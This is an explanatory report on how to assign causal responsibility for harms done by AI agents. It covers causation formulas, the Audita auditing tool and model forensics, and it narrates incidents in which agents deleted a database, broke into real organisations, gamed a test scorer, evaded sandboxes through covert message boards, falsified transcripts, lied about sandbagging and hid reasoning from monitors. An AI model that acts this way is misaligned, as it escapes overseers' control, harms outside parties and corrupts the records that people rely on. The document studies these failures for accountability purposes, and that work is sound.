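Which acts count as causes also depends on which harm is meant. Nothing Railway did after PocketOS's data was deleted could have caused the deletion, but Railway's delay in telling Crane about its offsite backups may also have been a cause of the weekend without bookings.

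### How much did each act matter?

Two events can both be causes although one mattered much more. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. An event that was not a cause gets 0. A cause gets

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each vote gets 1/6.

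| Event | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Monday's two approvals | No | Yes | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| The purchasing agent's order | No | Yes | Cause | 1 or 1/2 |
| The refunds agent's order | No | No | Not a cause | 0 |
| Wednesday's payment order | Yes | Yes | Cause | 1 |
| The missing freeze | Yes | Yes | Cause | 1 |

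The calculation above relies on the strange assumption that the refunds agent's order reached a full account and took nothing. If the investigator allows that assumption, no other change is needed and the purchasing agent's order has a degree of 1. If not, the investigator has to imagine that the refunds agent never sent its order, which is one change, so the degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss both answers for a similar case.

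The formula is most useful for large groups of agents. Suppose 700 interchangeable agents took part in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and any one of them could have broken in alone. One agent's action would make the difference only if the other 699 stayed out, so each agent's share of responsibility is 1/700. Whoever launched them has a responsibility of 1, because there would have been no attack without the launch. A company therefore cannot reduce its responsibility by running more copies, as long as the investigator examines the launch as well as the copies.

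These degrees are not shares of the damages. They add up to 1 for Monday's approvals, but to 2 both for Wednesday's payment order and missing freeze and for the 700 agents and their launch. Scaling them to add up to 1 would let a company reduce its share by adding relays. If a company sent a harmful command through two relays, each of which could have stopped it, all three parties would have a degree of 1, and the company's share would fall to a third.

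Halpern's 2014 paper calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". One alternative would halve the degree of responsibility for each extra change, and another would give some participants more weight than others. Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the formula, but people may also consider how many different ways an event could have become decisive.

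In the PocketOS case, the formula barely distinguishes between the parties. According to public accounts of the incident, the agent's command, the token in the file, the token's broad permissions and the lack of a delay at Railway were each decisive, so the formula assigns each a value of 1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what someone ought to have known. Crane thought the token could only manage domains, so on that belief alone the degree of blame for leaving it in a file would be close to 0. A lawyer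 for the rental businesses would argue that a careful company would have tested the token, and that the calculation should use what the test would have shown.

### Can a language model name the culprit?

A common approach is to have a language model read an agent team's log and name the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer realistic questions, often by searching the web. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

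The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

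Such results can still help a developer decide which agent to fix first. In the only hand-designed team, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall. But that is not enough evidence to accuse anyone of causing a particular loss.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) repeated the test with another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Depending on the method, the model found the right agent 41% to 51% of the time and the right step 26% to 34% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so neither set of scores is good evidence of what models could do in late 2026.

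The benchmark's other weakness is that it allows only one culprit, and a better model would not fix that. In the case of Monday's two approvals, any method that has to pick one agent will wrongly clear the other. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When failures, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive error, and the experts did not name that agent in their label.

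### How Audita works

Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, engineers at Duke University, published Audita in August 2026. It combines a protected record with the definitions of cause above, and is meant for teams of agents and robots. For the wholesaler, it would work roughly like this:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends to another. The message also lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect its author expects it to have. The software seals batches of messages with hashes and gives the seals to outsiders.
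2. The wholesaler defines the harm as a condition that a computer can check, such as money leaving the account for an unverified recipient. Audita traces the listed messages back from the harm to find everything that could have contributed.
3. It removes any command whose effect never arrived. Since the bank refused the refunds agent's order, that order drops out.
4. It grades the remaining events by the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the degree of responsibility. If an agent had a registered duty to act and did nothing, the omission counts as an event, which lets Audita grade the missing freeze.
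5. It replays the incident without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.
6. It reports separately on each participant's duty, breach and causal role, and on the harm, following the elements of negligence.

This last distinction covers cases where a participant broke a rule without affecting the outcome. If the refunds agent had skipped a required check before sending its order, Audita would report that the agent broke a rule but did not cause the loss.

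The grading is slow for large incidents because the software tries every combination of possible causes. With eight possible causes a query took about a second, and with 14 it took about a minute. The time roughly doubles with each additional cause, so 30 causes would take about 47 days. An investigator could not grade 700 agents individually and would have to treat identical ones as a group.

### How well it works in tests

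The first test used teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers calculated answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured how far the degrees of responsibility assigned by each method were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect match. A language model that named one culprit had an average error of 0.589. Audita's was 0.159, even in a version that was not given the right answers to the problems.

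In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver's mistake was one cause and the aggregator, which had a duty to combine the answers in a specified way, was another. An investigator who looked only for the original mistake would have missed the aggregator's role.

The second test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a facility with several robots. Audita matched the correct degrees in every type of accident tested. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita identified no culprit, but the language models named one every time, even when "none" was an available answer. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker because nobody had sent a required halt. Audita attributed these accidents to the omission, while the language models attributed them to an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt's list of suspects included the participant that should have sent the halt.

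Audita's perfect scores on CulpaBench are good evidence that it computes its definition of responsibility correctly, but not that the definition is the right one for a court. Du and Chen designed both Audita and CulpaBench, and they calculated the correct answers from that same definition, using a separate program that shared no code with Audita.

A rival method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, also gives graded answers. On the first test it came fairly close to Audita, with an error of 0.223, and it did better than Audita on the smallest of the three models tested.

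CulpaBench draws on 42 public records of robot accidents. In none of them were there two causes that could each have produced the accident alone, and where several things failed, the accident would not have happened without every one of those failures. Cases with two sufficient causes, which trouble theorists most, may therefore be rare in factories. They could be more common among software agents, because a company can easily run many copies of the same agent.

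### Framing an innocent agent

A dishonest agent can make an honest one a real cause of harm. Suppose a reporting agent posts the account balance every morning, and a payment agent controlled by an attacker follows a hidden rule. If the report appears, the payment agent sends $40,000 to a stranger and lists the report as its reason. If there is no report, it behaves normally. The report is then a but-for cause of the loss, with a degree of 1, and a replay without the report would confirm this. Protecting the record cannot help, because every message in it is genuine.

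Audita's defence is to separate involvement from culpability. It counts a participant as culpable only if the participant's conduct was a cause of the harm and broke a registered duty. A breach depends only on the messages the participant had received and what it sent or failed to send. The reporting agent posted a correct balance on time, so it was involved but not culpable, whatever other agents sign.

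Audita can also trace the framing back to its source. If the wholesaler has registered how the payment agent was supposed to behave, the software can replay the incident with that behaviour restored. The report is then no longer decisive, which shows that it was decisive because the payment agent had departed from its expected behaviour. In 600 similar simulated attacks, the victim's involvement rose to 1 every time, and Audita never found the victim culpable.

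Du and Chen prove that this protection holds, but they also describe their theorem as "sound by careful construction", because it follows largely from how they define culpability. The protection really comes from the list of duties, so a harmless agent could still be found culpable if a duty is badly written.

Du and Chen prove that no auditor limited to the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake that harms someone. Audita clears such agents, as negligence law would clear a careful person. The victim would then have to rely on strict liability or prove that the people who deployed the agent were careless.

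### When the assumptions fail

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions, and the incidents of 2026 give reasons to doubt each of them.

An exact replay needs the same model, software and random choices. It also needs an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests at once changes how the computer rounds its calculations. A deployer that rents a model over the internet controls none of this. In that case, Audita replays the incident many times with and without the suspected cause and compares how often the harm occurs. If an agent would delete a database in only one run out of 20, Du and Chen's formula requires more than 3,500 replays under each condition for 95% confidence. The result would also be a probability, not proof of what would have happened in the original incident.

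Replay is much more useful for testing ordinary software controls. To find out whether a 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's data, an engineer could turn on the delay in a test copy of Railway's service and send it the same command, without running the model.

Audita cannot detect influence that passes through unrecorded channels. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service for installing software, which a record of their official messages would have missed. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not attribute any to an innocent participant in 1,200 trials. A finding of guilt is therefore more reliable than a finding of innocence when agents may have communicated off the record.

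A signature shows that a key's owner signed something only if nobody else has used the key. Anyone who steals the reporting agent's key can sign a false balance and make that agent look at fault. The thief could be another agent that finds the key, as the PocketOS agent found Crane's token.

Missing records are less of a problem. If someone deletes one of Monday's two approvals after the software has sealed the record, Audita can no longer determine whether the remaining approval was one of two that were each sufficient or the sole cause of the payment. It therefore reports a range from 1/2 to 1 for that approval and identifies who issued the missing one. An unsigned log gives much less protection. Du and Chen forged entries in one and framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts.

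All of this evidence comes from simulations and test problems, not from real robots or working businesses. Audita also requires the harm to have occurred at a specific moment, so it would suit a case where a database was deleted better than one where an agent gave slightly biased advice for a year.

### What no calculation settles

The calculation cannot determine which duties existed. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of their incidents. In the PocketOS case, the same causes would put PocketOS in breach if deployers had to keep powerful keys away from agents, and Railway in breach if hosts had to delay irreversible deletions.

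A company that writes the register of duties alone could leave out the ones it is most likely to break. Courts can instead look to legislation, contracts and the conduct of a reasonable person. These standards can also affect what counts as a cause. Halpern's 2014 paper gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. A court could treat the belt as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law required, but would blame the circumstances of the crash if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force.

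A finding against an agent also doesn't identify who should pay. Audita's verdict identifies whoever held the signing key, which may be a program with no money. A court would have to connect that program to a company, for example through the record of who deployed it and gave it access. It would then apply the rules on fault, strict liability and contracts, which can divide the loss very differently from the calculated degrees. If one vendor supplied both of Monday's checking agents, it might owe the whole $40,000 even though each approval has a degree of 1/2. If its contract capped its liability at $5,000, the wholesaler would bear most of the loss.

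## How can one tell why the model acted as it did?

An investigator can read the record of what a model did to form theories about why it acted that way, then test them by running the model again with one detail changed. Knowing which agent did the damage is not enough to determine who is responsible or what to fix, because the same act can come from a mistake, an unclear instruction, an attack, a badly configured system or a tendency the model acquired in training.

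In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate linked the case to specification gaming, where an agent uses a loophole to achieve its goal in a way the user did not want. It added that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such behaviour more likely. The table gives five possible explanations, with invented details.

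| Kind of cause | What might have happened | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent took the other customer's entry for a duplicate of its user's | The agent's developer, by testing it on booking systems |
| Ambiguous instruction | The user wrote "get me into that class whatever it takes" | The user, by stating limits |
| Hostile input | A comment on the gym's website contained a hidden instruction to clear the list | The developer, by screening what the agent reads, and the gym, by removing the comment |
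| Faulty set-up | The booking system let any customer edit the waiting list | The gym's software supplier |
| Disposition from training | Training had rewarded the model for getting results by any route | The model's developer, by changing the training |

A permission check in the booking system would have protected the waiting list whichever of the five explanations is correct. But if the cause was the model's training, the agent could do the same thing on any other website without such a check.

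### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a systematic way to list the candidates. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the way the airline is run. For agents, they propose three classes of cause:

- **System factors** stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data, human feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the program that connects the model to its tools.
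- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent came across.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out its choice incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" to classify a model's behaviour, without assuming that the model thinks like a person.

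Each class requires different evidence. Training records and logs of software changes are evidence about system factors, while the user's request and the state of each tool are evidence about context. The model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, can be evidence about all three classes.

Even a developer with all this evidence may not find the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined badly.

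### What the framework adds to the PocketOS case

The contextual factors in the PocketOS deletion, such as the token's scope and the lack of a delay at Railway, are well documented, but the system factors are much less clear. Anthropic's training may have favoured finishing a task over stopping to ask, and Cursor's safeguards may not have covered a general-purpose web command. Checking these possibilities would require Anthropic's test results and a log of what each of Cursor's safeguards did that afternoon.

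Outsiders can see an agent's tokens and interfaces more easily than its training, which could mislead an investigator. Public accounts of an incident will tend to attribute it to context rather than training. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's logs.

At least four errors by the agent could explain the command Railway received. The agent might have overlooked a sign that the volume held live data. It might have seen the sign but assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment. It might have understood that the volume held live data but put fixing the mismatch ahead of its rules. Or it might have meant to delete a different volume and entered the wrong identifier. A clearer label from Railway could have prevented the second error but would have done little to prevent the third. The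 third error would be a stronger reason than the second to examine how Anthropic trained the model.

The reasoning the agent wrote before the command would help separate these explanations far more than the confession it gave Crane afterwards, but such text may not be kept for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them.

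### Testing an explanation

Model forensics, a young field, tries to test the theories the framework produces. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the purpose with the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it deleted the code to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

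*Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a two-step method for investigating a model's motives. Researchers first read the model's written reasoning for possible motives. They then change its surroundings in ways that should affect its behaviour if it has a particular motive, and see whether they do. Nobody can check the answer against the model's true motive, so the researchers rely on separate experiments that support the same conclusion. They practised the method in six simulated settings where models did something worrying.

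Aditya and Gerson carried out a similar set of investigations. In one, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor ethnic minorities. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never added one, so the surveillance material triggered the warnings.

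When the possible motives were removed one at a time, taking out the ethical content cut the rate of warnings to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. But the model's concern was not purely ethical. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29% and the company's landlords in 11%, and it seemed most likely to warn people who could lose money by acting on the email.

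Testing causes separately can miss a weak cause when stronger ones are present. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but after the researchers had removed several other motives, the same change cut warnings from 19% to 3%. Similarly, when either of two approvals would have been sufficient, each can look irrelevant under the but-for test.

In another investigation, DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test and found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, admitting that the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 falsely answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower with the same motive, which suggests that R1 was trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier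 conduct rather than acting on an objection to weapons. Simple confusion about the question was also unlikely, because R1 concealed the tampering in only one of 86 runs when the earlier copy had done it for fun.

These studies cannot establish how often an alarming act in a real incident has a harmless explanation, because Aditya and Gerson designed their settings to produce behaviour with unclear causes. The division into innocent and sinister is also too simple. *Model Incrimination* found that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort. That is much less frightening than a wish to deceive, but a customer whose agent skipped the backup would be no better off. The researchers found no sign that the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes, though flaws in their tests limited their confidence.

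An engineer could use the same method in the PocketOS case by restoring the agent's session to the moment before the command, adding a line that identifies the volume as the live database, and running the model many times. If the model usually stopped, misunderstanding would better explain the original action, but if it usually carried on, there would be more reason to blame its training.

### Two causes in Anthropic's incidents

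Anthropic has applied such methods to real break-ins. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. A longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access.

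In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It withdrew that diagnosis in September. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also judged the models' conduct misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developer did not want. It found that the models' reasoning was biased towards evidence for carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

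The evidence of bias is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the model had received, without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. With extra signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before, which suggests recklessness. But when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model may have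 been willing to risk harm but not to cause it knowingly, or it may have needed unreasonably strong proof before it treated anything as real.

Momentum also seems to have contributed. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model broke into neighbouring systems while looking for its practice target, which the test had automatically shut down. When Anthropic reran that session with an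 explicit option to abandon the task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The lack of that option was therefore probably also a cause, and whoever wrote the exercise could easily have included it.

The misconfiguration and the models' conduct can both be causes because the harm required both. A reckless model could not have reached anyone without an internet connection, and even with one, a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real company would have done little or no damage. Fixing only one cause would leave a risk, because the same reckless model could exploit another gap, or another reckless model could exploit this one. So neither Anthropic nor its partner could clear itself merely by proving that the other cause contributed.

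Anthropic was investigating its own models, so some of its conclusions deserve more trust than others. Its finding of misalignment is more credible because it went against the company's interests. Its assurances that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and is not a new kind of misalignment, serve those interests and need more outside checking. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and its staff could not verify every grade by hand. To its credit, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access for an independent investigation. It found the transcripts behind the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR.

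According to the assessment, Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definitive cause. The bias did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined, and adding exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced it. A plaintiff could cite those exercises as a precaution but could still struggle to show that a careful developer would have known to use them earlier.

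### How far written reasoning counts as evidence

Written reasoning has a great advantage over a later confession because the model produced it at the time. It can also be surprisingly explicit. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. An investigator who finds such a plan, followed by the act it describes, has good evidence of what happened.

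The reasons a model gives for its actions are weaker evidence. When Aditya and Gerson made Kimi K2.5 justify its edits to the funding email, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics in 84% of cases, even though the ethical content had the largest effect on what it did. What a model writes can still affect its behaviour. Repeatedly replacing sentences in which DeepSeek R1 appealed to its earlier self reduced its deception from 46.9% to 33%, though most of the deception remained.

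A model's answers to questions about its past actions depend on how the questions are worded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. This is another reason to give little weight to the PocketOS agent's confession. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its mistaken diagnosis in July came from taking the models' written reasoning at face value.

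Automated monitors can also be misled by a model's stated reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led them to treat its actions as harmless. A monitor that compared those claims with the network addresses the model had contacted would have been harder to mislead.

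Training can make reasoning even less informative. Ezell and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer who sees fewer open plans to cheat after such training therefore cannot conclude that the model is cheating less.

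An admission of cheating in a model's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than a denial or no mention of it. If the reasoning shows no sign of cheating, an investigator still has to check whether the developer ever trained the model not to show such signs. The investigator would need to see the training records, because the developer's word alone would not be enough.

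## Who should investigate an agent incident, and with what access?

The company that ran the agents has to start the investigation, because it holds the records and may need to shut the agents down. If the harm is serious, investigators independent of the company should also examine the incident. They need to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, question staff and examine the training data. The best-known outside investigation so far, into the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, had only some of this access, and only because OpenAI agreed.

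### The Hugging Face incident

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the incident to May. The company was training research models in sandboxes and intended many of the agents to work alone, without internet access. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking for it in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found notes like this and left their own, which turned the service into an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

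OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message board activity and some of the internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not recognise the importance of these findings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The staff on call linked the alert to the message board and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

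By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, collect more credentials, and copy private code and some data.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, not yet knowing it was involved, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and their activity there triggered the alert that finally led to a full investigation. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

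### What METR and Redwood found

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

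About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack. About 95% of these 700 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

The investigators' main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, and much less to find answers, according to METR. Each ExploitGym task is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent may use only one specified flaw in the target program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained each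 flag. They were trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board took part. Platformer notes that METR's automated search found only three to six agents that briefly considered telling a person.

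Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making the record of an action differ from what they had done. All the falsifications that METR found were small and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human investigators. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes, so the transcripts alone would not have been enough, even if OpenAI had handed over every one. The team checked them against the message board by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agent that had written each.

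### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July were outside those dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

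The investigation excluded the questions that a court would probably care about most: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents might have cooperated so readily because OpenAI had trained them to work in teams, but the investigators could not follow this up.

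OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could describe the terms of the investigation and state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR wrote that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The marked omissions include details of how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

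The investigators also could not run the research model. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not test the agents' stated reasons by rerunning their sessions, a method Anthropic used for its own incidents.

The volume of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. To check automated summaries of the transcripts, the team could have compared 60 randomly chosen summaries with the full text. If the team had found no serious errors, it could have been about 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 20 contained any. But at 100 hours per transcript, the reading would have taken 6,000 hours, or a year's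 work for all three investigators.

They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. Its mistakes included overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but was not confident it would have noticed such lies.

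Where possible, an investigator should avoid this by using a model from a different developer. OpenAI had good reason not to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the team could have run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own machines. That model might have been weaker and made more mistakes, but probably different ones, so the team could have compared its results with GPT-5.6 Sol's to decide which transcripts to read themselves.

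### Was it independent?

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigation. The strongest evidence for this is how OpenAI responded to complaints. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by its staff. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. By the end, the investigators believed they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

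Critics paid more attention to who controlled the investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything. Other critics do not consider the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and could decide not to invite the same people next time.

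The investigators admit that this second pressure affected them. METR writes that not wanting to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by the conclusions. METR does not depend on OpenAI for income, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does depend on OpenAI for access, which money from other sources cannot replace.

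The critics are right about the terms, but the findings are still useful. The report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the motive it gives for the attack differs from the one OpenAI emphasised. It is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it should not count as evidence that OpenAI behaved responsibly, because the investigators did not examine OpenAI's conduct.

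After the report came out, according to Blumenthal, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written over several weeks on an abandoned German website. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* adds that researchers then reported at least ten more sites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Investigators who were free to look for a wider pattern might have found these posts and sites first. METR had even heard from OpenAI staff that the models had been improvising message boards since May.

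### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period than METR's and openly describes several failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Without the report, the public might not have known about the 27 June alert or the decision to let the test continue.

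A shorter summary published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes more than the technical report in places. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should have". The summary's wording would be much more useful to an opposing lawyer because it comes close to admitting that OpenAI fell short of its own standards.

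The summary also contains evidence that precautions were available. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI put the models into the setup that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. That explains why it tested without the ChatGPT setup better than it explains why it didn't run the monitors, which could have raised an alarm without making the models less capable.

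OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was agents looking up solutions online. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since OpenAI itself writes that most of the agents already had the right flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Both OpenAI and METR say that impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The disagreement about motive affects what OpenAI should fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to find out how it will be graded.

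OpenAI believes the agents' cooperation, which METR could not investigate, grew out of training in which agents worked together legitimately. It reports that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This account may well be correct, but no outsider has checked it against the training data. Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's remedies either. One is a new rule for the most severe alerts, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

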